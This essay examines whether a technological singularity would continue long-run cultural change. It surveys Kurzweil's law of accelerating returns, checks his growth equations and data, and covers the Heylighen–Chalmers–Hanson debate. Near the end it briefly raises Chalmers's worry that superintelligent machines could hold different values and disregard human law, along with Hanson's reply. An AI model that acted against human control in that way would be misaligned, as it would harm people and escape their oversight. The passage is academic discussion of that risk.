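# Whether the technological singularity would continue long-run cultural change or break from it

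## What "singularity" means, and three ways the future could continue the past

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs as we know them cannot continue. People who expect one disagree about its cause. Some see it as the late stage of an acceleration that has run through biological evolution, human culture and many technologies. Others see it as a break with that history, caused by machine intelligence. A third view is that long-run change will continue without a singularity.

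Some of the disagreement is about words. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings of the term in the literature and noted that many writers combine several. One is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, nearly the opposite of what most readers would expect. Another is literally infinite progress, which few authors, if any, think plausible. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, calls the usage inconsistent and says researchers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) no longer use the word much.

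### The history of the word

The idea of a technological singularity is older than the name. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Moor and colleagues trace it to the American writer Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a law of acceleration and suggested measuring technological progress by the coal a society burns. In 1909 Adams drew history as a curve climbing towards a vertical line and expected the curve to reach that line in about 2025.

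The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which some quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as density does at the centre of a black hole. Its first known application to technology is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a fellow mathematician, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". This is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later authors often print it as von Neumann's own statement. It does not mention intelligent machines.

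Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the singularity to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel discussion. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. There he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. He complained that this made realistic fiction about the distant future impossible, since an author who wanted an intelligible world more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between. In the 2001 interview, he said that he and von Neumann both had in mind a future that nobody could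 know in advance, but that for him the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than a human. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon after.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted a singularity around 2045 based on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress at an exponentially rising rate because each stage builds the tools for the next. Kurzweil is the best-known defender of the smooth curve, but Eden and colleagues point out that he also calls the outcome a "rupture in the fabric of human history". The two descriptions are compatible, because technology can advance along a smooth curve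 and still upend people's lives when it reaches a certain level.

### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

Eden and colleagues settled on two features common to the various accounts, acceleration and discontinuity. They treated the pair as necessary and sufficient for a text to count as about a technological singularity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, added superintelligence as a third feature and explained that the earlier definition had left it out because it seemed implied.

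Authors who write about acceleration measure different things: the computations per second that a dollar buys, the growth rate of the economy, the energy that flows through a system per unit of mass, or the time between milestones such as the first vertebrates and the first humans. One of these measures can show acceleration while another does not, so a claim of acceleration means little unless its author names the quantity.

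In this literature, "discontinuity" usually means a turning point in human history or a limit to foresight, and rarely a gap in a graph. Writers compare the limit to foresight to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. Superintelligence is intelligence so far above the human level that measures such as IQ tests stop making sense.

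An account can stress some of these features and leave out others. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the next step is no more important than earlier rises in complexity. Writing in 1970, the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler described acceleration and a historic turning point, but their turning point was the move to an economy based on knowledge, which requires no superhuman mind. An account can also do without acceleration. In a simple model that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low start. The machines seem useless for a long time, then pass through the narrow band between a dull person and a brilliant one and keep improving. To people watching, this steady progress looks like a sudden leap.

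### Three schools and their strong claims

In a 2007 essay first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools. He gave each a modest core claim and a much stronger claim.

The first school is accelerating change, with Kurzweil as its main advocate. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so people are wrong to expect the future to bring roughly as much change as the past did. In the strong version, technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive.

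Yudkowsky called a second school, based on Vinge's argument, the event horizon. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress for the last hundred thousand years. The school's core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything in most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, just as you can't know where a chess program will move unless you play as well as it does.

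The intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky advocates, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Its core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds design the next improvement and become smarter still. The strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away, at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, until it reaches physical limits.

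Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. If technology is speeding up, the tools for improving intelligence will arrive sooner, and if better minds then build better minds, a strange future is likely. The strong claims are harder to combine. A forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the strong event horizon, which rules out such forecasts. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve. Yudkowsky gave no example of a conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. That conflict seems the mildest, although the claim that superintelligence will arrive quickly and stop only at physical limits is itself a prediction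 about minds that are supposed to be unpredictable.

### Four growth curves

Much of the argument concerns the shape of a growth curve, and four shapes come up repeatedly. They differ in their relative growth rate, which is the growth in each period as a share of the level already reached.

In exponential growth this rate is constant, as with compound interest. If *x* is the quantity and *r* the rate, then d*x*/d*t* = *rx*. In double exponential growth the rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's law has this second level because he expects a process to attract more resources as it becomes more effective. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the level reached. The simplest case is d*x*/d*t* = *rx*², and starting from 1 its solution is *x* = 1/(1 − *rt*), which becomes infinite at the finite time *t* = 1/*r*. Logistic growth has a ceiling *K* and follows d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*).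 Far below the ceiling the last factor is close to 1, so the curve is nearly exponential. As *x* approaches *K*, the factor falls to zero and growth stops.

In this example, a quantity starts at 1 and at first grows by 10 per cent a period, compounded continuously. For the double exponential, the growth rate also rises by 10 per cent a period. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Period | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
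|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10.0 | 2.32 |
| 20 | 7.39 | 595 | none (infinite at period 10) | 5.06 |
| 40 | 54.6 | about 2 × 10²³ | none | 9.04 |

After two periods, an observer whose data had a 5 per cent error could not tell any of the four apart. The hyperbola soon stands out, but the exponential and logistic curves are still within about 6 per cent of each other at period 9, even though only the logistic curve has a ceiling.

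Small differences in the growth mechanism matter as much as errors in the data. Sandberg discusses a general equation for the growth of knowledge, d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ, in which the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential forever at φ = 1, but at any higher value knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. With the table's starting rate and φ = 1.1, this would happen at period 100. Sandberg thinks that a model can describe growth well for a time and then fail near its singular point, where some factor outside the model takes over, and that the singular point is then a sign of a change of regime.

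World population is the standard warning against extrapolating fast growth. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 one famous model extended the hyperbola to an infinite population in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the case to argue that believers in a singularity must show not only that growth is fast today but that it will last through many further multiplications. He also shows how much depends on the choice of curve. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

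### Continuity of trend, of cause and of agents

To ask whether the singularity would continue the past is to ask at least three things.

Continuity of trend means that a measured quantity, such as output, computing power or the rate of invention, stays on the path its past would predict, even if that path is steep. If economic history has been hyperbolic, an enormous surge would continue the trend, and another century of steady growth at 2 or 3 per cent would depart from it. People who agree about what is coming can therefore disagree about whether to call it a break, because they have fitted different curves to the past.

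Continuity of cause means that future change has the same kinds of causes as past change. One of the main candidates in human history is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent. A carpenter with a steel saw, for example, relies on mining, smelting and toolmaking that no single person could have worked out from scratch.

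Continuity of agents means that humans, or beings who carry on human culture, still bring about the change. Eden insists on distinguishing a singularity of artificial superintelligence from one of posthuman superintelligence, in which people merge with their technology and amplify their own minds. The second could look as abrupt as the first on any graph and still leave our descendants in charge.

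The history of the computer chip shows how one of these kinds of continuity can hold without the others. Between 1971 and 2014 Moore's law held while, according to an economic review that Thorstad cites, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. Firms made up for the fall by adding labour and capital. If AI systems took over this research, and their extra effort exactly offset its growing difficulty, chips would keep improving at the same pace. A graph of that improvement would not reveal the year of the handover, although the cause of progress would have changed completely, and so would the agents if people no longer chose what to work on. The trend could also flatten without any new cause, if the same engineers using the same methods reached a physical limit.

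Whether a cause counts as the same also depends on how broadly we describe it. If intelligence has always been the source of technology, which is Yudkowsky's core claim, then a machine that invents things is the old cause in a stronger form. If the source was instead a large population of people who taught, copied and corrected one another over thousands of years, then a single machine that improves itself in isolation would be a new cause. On that view, a society of machines that learned from human writings and from each other would be harder to classify.

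## Kurzweil's case that the singularity completes a long acceleration

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats biological evolution and technology as two stages of one process that has been speeding up for billions of years. In his account, without machine intelligence the acceleration would run into the limits of the human brain.

### The law in steps

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts from a feedback loop in which each stage builds the tools for the next. Once organisms had DNA, for instance, each new variation could start from a stored record of what had worked before. Engineers now use each generation of computers to design the next. Kurzweil infers that the "returns" of such a process (its speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power) rise exponentially along with its rate of progress.

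In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil argues that order builds up along the way. He defines order as how well information fits a purpose, such as survival for an organism or making money for a program that picks shares. More data does not necessarily mean more order, and a theory that ties together several older ones may increase order while making things simpler.

Another feedback is financial. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, which gives the law its second level of exponential growth. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005, and research budgets grew with it.

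Kurzweil describes the long exponential as a chain of S-curves, one for each method, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. He calls each method a paradigm and says that it grows slowly, then explosively, then levels off. As it levels off, investors look for a replacement, and usually one is already in use in some niche. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios and were ready to replace them.

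Kurzweil sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution by faster means. The process moved from DNA to tools when a species combined rational thought with an opposable thumb. Other animals make tools, but humans keep a record of each stage and build the next one on it. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, while *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. The wheel and the control of fire took tens of thousands of years, and by AD 1000 a major change took a century or two.

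Critics of exponential forecasts often cite Australia's rabbits, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on the order it has built up and on the variety of its surroundings, and that both are "relatively unbounded". He accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but he expects computing to reach that limit only after this century. His reply is weaker for the other feedback he describes, growing spending on computers, because that spending can't outgrow the economy forever.

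### Six epochs and three revolutions

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his best-known book, Kurzweil (2005) divides history since the Big Bang into epochs according to where information is stored. It is stored first in the structure of atoms and molecules, then in DNA, then in the nervous systems of animals, and then in the hardware and software that people design. In the fifth epoch human intelligence merges with technology, and in the sixth this merged intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter across the universe for computation. Each epoch uses the methods of the previous one to create something faster. Kurzweil notes that the most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while computing capacity was doubling roughly every year.

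To show the acceleration, Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web on logarithmic scales, with the time before the present on one axis and the time to the next milestone on the other. The points fall near a straight line, and combining fifteen lists of key events gives a similar picture, though critics dispute how people choose such events. The slope of the line means that the gap after each milestone is roughly a constant fraction of the time from that milestone to the present. This is hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at about the date of the chart. Kurzweil claims elsewhere that the rate doubles every ten years, which would produce a different curve.

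In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicts three overlapping revolutions in the coming decades, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetics involves reprogramming the body's information processes, for example to slow ageing. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules, and includes "nanobots", robots about the size of a blood cell. Kurzweil considers robotics, which includes AI, the most important of the three.

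The revolutions depend on one another. Kurzweil thinks human-level AI needs both computing capacity that matches the brain's and the software of intelligence, and that the best source for that software is the brain. Cheaper computing improves brain scanners, and by around 2030 nanobots in the capillaries would scan every relevant connection from close up. Engineers would then build the brain's methods into machines, which would improve their own designs. He wrote in 2001 that the singularity comes from many intertwined technologies, "not from the exponential explosion of computation alone."

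Machine intelligence is thus one product of the general acceleration, and the acceleration later depends on it. Kurzweil says this explicitly in answering the objection that technical change must eventually become too fast for humans to follow. He agrees that unaided humans could not keep up, but writes that the shift to nonbiological intelligence "will enable the trend to continue". So he claims that the trend continues through a change in what does the inventing. The cause stays the same only in the most general sense, in which DNA, brains and computers all count as evolutionary processes that build on their own results.

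In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin called Moore's law the key to its argument about AI. Kurzweil's own figures show why his argument depends so heavily on computing. In 2001 he reported that technology was shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, so lengths halved roughly every four years, while computing power per dollar was doubling every year.

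### How much progress fits into a century

Kurzweil says that computing power doubles every year, while the overall pace of technical change doubles about every ten years. This pace has no natural unit, so he counts progress in years at the rate of the year 2000. He calculates that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 such years of progress, and that the first hundred will take only 25 calendar years.

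Anyone can check these figures. If the rate starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it is 2^(*t*/10) after *t* years. The total progress over *T* years is the area under that curve:

(10 / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1), or about 14.43 × (2^(*T*/10) − 1)

Over a full century, the bracketed term is 1,023 and the total is about 14,800 years of progress at the starting rate. The total reaches 100 years after about 30 calendar years.

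Kurzweil's numbers are more dramatic than that because he also assumes that the acceleration is itself growing, so the doublings come closer together. This assumption explains why both figures differ from the simple calculation in the same direction, and why in 2001 he credited the twentieth century with about 25 years of progress, whereas projecting ten-year doublings backwards would give 14.

But the rising acceleration he describes can't produce both future figures on a single curve, even with the latitude that "on the order of" allows. To fit a hundred years of progress into 25, the rate would have to double about every 7.4 years on average. If the doublings never slowed after that, the century would bring more than 120,000 years of progress. A total of 20,000 requires doublings only slightly shorter than ten years.

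In the 2005 book, Kurzweil puts the same idea another way, saying that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, extends this sequence and argues that, taken literally, it soon becomes absurd. He has a point if each block of twenty years' worth of progress takes half as long as the one before, because the times then add up to 28 years and progress becomes infinite in 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubles every ten years, successive blocks take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years, and they keep getting shorter without progress ever becoming infinite.

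### The mathematical model

The 2001 essay includes a small model of computing, which Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, sets out more cleanly. *V* is computing power per unit of cost. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

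*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Substituting one into the other gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge then grows at the constant relative rate *c*₁*c*₂, which is ordinary exponential growth, and computing power grows with it. Kurzweil calls the assumptions conservative because, in practice, the gains from better circuits and better algorithms multiply.

He then adds *N*, the resources devoted to computation, and assumes that they grow exponentially as well:

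*N* = *c*₃*e*^(*c*₄*t*)

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃*e*^(*c*₄*t*) × *W*

Dividing by *W* shows that the relative growth rate is now *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃*e*^(*c*₄*t*), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating gives ln *W* = (*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄)*e*^(*c*₄*t*) plus a constant, so knowledge is an exponential of an exponential. The final formula in the 2001 version contains a slip. It raises a constant to a power of *t* and then raises the result to a power of *t* again, which puts *t*² in the exponent, and the growth rate of such a curve rises only linearly.

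Kurzweil's verbal account says that resources grow because the technology improves, but in his equations they grow with time, whatever happens to *V*. If spending instead rose in proportion to computing power, d*W*/d*t* would be proportional to *W*² and growth would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil rejects growth laws of this kind because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data fit a double exponential.

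Kurzweil also derives the double exponential from network effects. Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, suggested that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. Kurzweil thinks this estimate is too high, since doubling the size of the internet does not double its value to him, and he puts the value at *n* log *n*. With a term of this form in the growth equation, knowledge follows a double exponential and stays finite. A squared term would have sent it to infinity, so the model's long-run behaviour depends on a fine judgement about how a network's value grows.

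### The record of 49 machines

For evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They run from electromechanical devices like those of the 1890 and 1900 US censuses, through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, to integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale steady exponential growth is a straight line. His points curved upwards, and he fitted this formula to them:

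calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Readers can compare it with the doubling times he reports. The last row uses a later figure from Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*.

| Period | Doubling time Kurzweil reports | Doubling time from the 2001 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | 2.8 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | 2.0 years |
| Around 2000 | 1 year | 1.2 years |
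| 2005–2023 | about 16 months | about 12 months |

The formula fits the twentieth century well because Kurzweil chose its constants to fit. The years after 2005 are a real test, and they don't show the predicted speed-up. Kurzweil says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as when the 2005 book appeared. The 2001 formula predicts a 220,000-fold increase between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times as much, with the doubling time falling to 11 months by 2024.

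Kurzweil now describes the trend differently. His 2024 book shows the price-performance of computing from 1939 to 2023 as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, and he called it "absolutely straight" in an interview with the radio programme Science Friday. The new chart leaves out the slow machines of the early decades, which explains some of the change. But in his earlier account, the doubling time fell from two years to one after 1950, whereas a straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the doubling time stayed constant.

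### Does the law explain the trend?

Kurzweil has a good argument that something more than Moore's law is at work. The improvement in computing began decades before there was a chip industry, and it survived four changes of technology. So even if Moore's law was only a set of industry expectations and goals, as Randy Isaac of IBM held, those goals can't explain all of the improvement. A feedback in which better tools help make better tools is a reasonable candidate for the cause.

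The equations are weaker as an explanation. In the model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to *N*, the resources devoted to computation. The fitted growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, so *N* should have risen by the same factor, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Yet Kurzweil himself describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects to more than a trillion dollars in about sixty years. If resources worked as the model assumes, computing should have sped up far more than it did.

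The obvious way to fix the model is to assume that research gets harder as knowledge accumulates, so that each dollar buys less progress. The falling productivity of chip research under Moore's law supports this assumption. But then the feedback alone no longer produces steady exponential growth. Budgets must also rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns gives no reason why they should.

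Kurzweil's equations leave out paradigms, although the exponential depends on a new one arriving whenever an old one fades. He argues that new paradigms will arrive because pressure builds and money flows into alternatives. These incentives make it likely that people will search for a successor, but not that one exists or that they will find it in time. His evidence is four successful transitions between paradigms in computing, a small sample from an industry he chose because it kept improving.

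In *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer suspects that Kurzweil picked favourable examples and left out technologies that didn't follow his law. One reply objects that the charge is of little use without specifics. A possible example is the cruising speed of ordinary airliners, which has barely changed since the 1960s. A defender could answer that flight is not an information technology, and Kurzweil's later wording allows this answer. In 2001 he applied the law to "all of technology", but his 2024 book states it for information technologies such as computing, which get cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design.

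The law is best supported as a summary of how computing has improved and a plausible partial explanation of why. It does not establish whether the growth rate rises or stays steady, and those two patterns lead to very different futures. Kurzweil cited a rising rate in support of the law in 2001 and a steady one in 2024.

### A smooth curve and a rupture

Kurzweil expects a "rupture" in human history, but he writes that the growth curve itself has "no discontinuity, no rupture", because growth rates stay finite however large they become. Change would seem instantaneous to people with unenhanced brains, while people who had merged with their technology would think fast enough to follow it. He compares this apparent rupture to the growth of the early internet. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public did not notice. A decade later it grew from 20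 million to 80 million in the same time, and the web seemed to appear suddenly.

We can't date such a moment from an exponential curve alone. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth becomes explosive. In 2005 he wrote that the trends were just reaching it, and in 2024 that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s. But an exponential looks the same everywhere once the vertical axis is rescaled, so the apparent knee moves with the scale. To get a date, he has to compare the curve with something outside it.

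Kurzweil compares computing power with the human brain. The 2001 essay estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The 2005 book uses 10¹⁶. In both, he predicts that $1,000 of computing will match one human brain in about 2023 and all human brains combined in about 2049.

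AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil arrives at a singularity in 2045. He projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Even if annual spending on computation stayed at its 2005 level of more than $10¹¹, one year's purchases would then come to 10²⁵ calculations per second, a tenth of the capacity he assigns to the whole human race. He places the singularity later, when machine intelligence exceeds biological intelligence by a factor of billions. AI Impacts concludes that the date rests largely on extrapolating hardware trends and on a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society.

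Kurzweil has argued that errors in guessing the brain's complexity hardly matter. He wrote in 2001 that if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he thought, machines would need only about nine more years to match it, and if it were a billion times more complex, they would need 24. Those short delays depend on double exponential growth. With steady doublings every sixteen months, the delays would be about 13 and 40 years.

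### The dates since 2024

The 2024 book keeps Kurzweil's main dates: 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges who converse by text can't tell it from a human, and 2045 for the singularity. Slower hardware improvement would by itself push the singularity past 2045, unless his estimate of the computation needed has also fallen. In the Science Friday interview he stood by both dates but said that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029.

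He has said much the same since. In an interview about the book, described in *Beyond AGI* by the podcast network TWiT, he kept 2029 as his date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes a conversation on the *Moonshots* podcast 61 years into his career in AI, which would put it in about 2025. In that conversation, he expected much that would resemble AGI in 2026, but not enough to convince people, and still predicted the singularity for 2045.

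Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI for 2029, but he may have raised the standard for it since he first gave that date in 1999. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of the same conversation, he no longer defines human-level AI by the Turing test, which would only require a system to match an ordinary person. The system would now need expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. The summary also gives a thousandfold increase in human intelligence by 2045, whereas the 2024 book gives a millions-fold increase.

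### Merger and the claim to remain human

For Kurzweil, continuity of agents depends on people merging with machines. In 2001 and 2005 he expected nanobots to enter the brain through its capillaries and link neurons to computers. His 2024 book predicts that brain–computer interfaces will connect the upper layers of the neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s, making AI "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, quotes his prediction that people will be funnier, sexier and better at music, and will have more of everything we value in humans.

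Kurzweil's claim that civilisation will "remain human" rests partly on this technology and partly on his definition of human. He argues that the coming intelligence will derive from human design, and that our civilisation already combines humans and machines. In his view, the drive to go beyond our limits is what makes us human, so "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". This definition is so broad that it is hard to see what would count as a break, except machines with no human origin.

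Kurzweil expects the share of thinking done by biological brains to shrink to almost nothing. He treats the combined capacity of all living people's brains as fixed, at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, while nonbiological capacity keeps doubling. Superhuman intelligences would act as "transcendent servants" to people who declined enhancement, and would need only a trivial part of their power to look after them.

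A civilisation could carry on human culture even if no individual survived the merger, and Kurzweil himself questions whether individuals would. If someone scanned Kurzweil's brain and built a perfect copy, he concludes, the copy would not be him, because the original would still be there. If surgeons instead replaced his neurons a few at a time with artificial ones until none of the old brain was left, he would not seem to disappear at any point, but the result would be the same as copying him and then destroying the original. Against this, he notes that the body replaces its own particles all the time, and he leaves the matter open.

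Kurzweil's timetable poses a more practical problem. He expects human-level machines by 2029 but doesn't expect them to be linked to the human neocortex until the 2030s. He also expects machines to improve their own designs in a cycle that unaided humans can't follow. So for some years, the most capable designers could be machines that are not yet connected to human brains.

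## The case that the singularity is a stage of cultural evolution

Kurzweil measures intelligence in calculations per second and compares machines with human brains, individually or combined. Several other writers say this overlooks cumulative culture. They think an intelligence greater than any one person's has existed for as long as people have taught one another. If so, a singularity would result from the same cumulative culture, and machines would join people in carrying it on.

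### Heylighen's global brain

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that the singularity is a stage of cultural evolution in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He wrote the paper for a symposium on the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that intelligent machines would design far more intelligent ones. Heylighen criticized the idea of an AI that improves itself inside a computer, cut off from the world.

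His argument rests on the claim that knowledge and values come from biological and cultural evolution. Biological evolution gave people senses and drives that suit their surroundings, and cultural evolution gave them language, methods and norms. Both worked by trial and error, over far more trials than any individual could make. A system needs values to distinguish improvements from changes for the worse.

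A closed system has no such source, and Heylighen expects its self-improvement to peter out. He compares it to taking square roots repeatedly. Starting from 65,536, the results are 256, 16, 4, 2, 1.41 and 1.19, falling towards 1. Starting from 0.0001, they rise towards 1. After a while, further steps add almost nothing. Heylighen concludes that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in what he calls the global brain, a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. The ability would belong to the network as a whole, and no single machine or person in it would need to be superhuman.

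The square root example shows that a closed process can converge, but not that it must. Repeated doubling, for example, does not converge. Whether self-improvement converges depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps with the next, a point Chalmers considers crucial to his own argument.

Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that if embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put the AI in a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. They could also simulate a brain along with its physical and cultural environment, though this would take more computing power than simulating the brain alone. Chalmers was intrigued by the idea that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it converged. But Heylighen's only reason for expecting this lack was that values need a rich environment, so the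 worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

This works as a defence of superintelligent machines in general, but not of the isolated machine that Heylighen was attacking. It also leaves open whose culture the AI would have. An AI that developed among people would be part of something like the global brain, but one that developed among other machines might take very little from human culture.

Some of Heylighen's remarks about AI are now out of date. Awret (2012) reports in his *Introduction* to the symposium that Heylighen thought nobody could successfully simulate senses that evolution had honed over hundreds of millions of years, and that an AI confined to a virtual environment would be much less capable. Language models have since learned to solve hard problems in mathematics and graduate-level science without a body. They learned from a vast amount of human writing, which supports his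 claim that knowledge comes from culture, but their success also suggests that a system can acquire much of a culture's knowledge without living in it.

### Hanson on ordinary growth

The economist Robin Hanson accepted Chalmers's conclusion but denied that it needed a special argument. His *Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict* (2012), written for the same symposium, derives it from historical trends. Chalmers's argument ended with a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as a human is beyond a mouse. Hanson replied that for many mental tasks, our civilisation is already that far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago. He thinks a civilisation's total capacity matters more than an individual's, because curing diseases or ending poverty would depend on the total.

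Individual IQ scores have also risen in rich countries, by about three points a decade for roughly a century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Hanson expected cultural development and rising scores to lead eventually to the vastly greater intelligence that Chalmers had described.

Chalmers objected that Hanson had ignored the timescale. At three points a decade, IQ would rise 90 points in 300 years, which would produce remarkable people but nothing like the gap between a human and a mouse. Economic and cultural development might do more, but by Hanson's own account it had taken 100,000 years to open such a gap. Chalmers saw no argument that the same increase would happen within a few centuries.

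Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and every thousand years among farmers, and that the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years over the past century. At these rates, the last 100,000 years brought about one doubling under foraging, five under farming and seven in the past century, plus a few in the early industrial period. Three more centuries at the recent pace would bring twenty, making the economy about a million times larger. If the size of the economy is a fair measure of what a civilisation can do, Hanson's argument only needs recent growth to continue for three times as long as it already has, without speeding up again. Chalmers could still answer that an economy a million times larger need not be a million times more intelligent.

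Chalmers and Hanson also differ over what the trend includes. Chalmers treats culture and rising IQ as alternatives to AI, while Hanson counts improving machines as part of the historical growth and expects them to advance faster than human biology. Hanson is therefore arguing that the trend would continue, which could be true even if machines alone drove it.

### Conflict between generations

Hanson's second argument concerns Chalmers's fear that superintelligent machines would compete with people and act on different values. Hanson sees this as a case of the ordinary conflict between generations. Older people face successors more capable than themselves and depend on them in old age. Values also change, and Hanson thinks most of our ancestors from a few centuries ago would dislike many of the ways our loyalties have changed. He uses "descendants" loosely to mean whatever originates from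 us and takes its form from us, which includes machines.

Societies already have ways of handling these conflicts. People save for a retirement in which they depend on others to keep promises to them. In principle, they could also leave money to descendants on condition that they stay loyal to some cause, although courts enforce few such terms. Hanson would strengthen the law on retirement and bequest contracts. He considers this far easier and safer than trying to prove that AI systems will always have benign values.

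Chalmers replied that the comparison fails because of the difference in power. People might have too little to offer the machines, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He pointed to what has happened when human societies invaded others.

In *When Is "Soon"?*, a blog post written in response, Hanson said that such a gap makes sense if a single machine suddenly grows powerful enough to take over the world, but much less sense if civilisation as a whole speeds up. People many generations apart have always differed enormously in power. Conflicts between generations stayed manageable because those that overlapped had roughly comparable power, and Hanson sees no reason why this should change if each generation follows the last more quickly.

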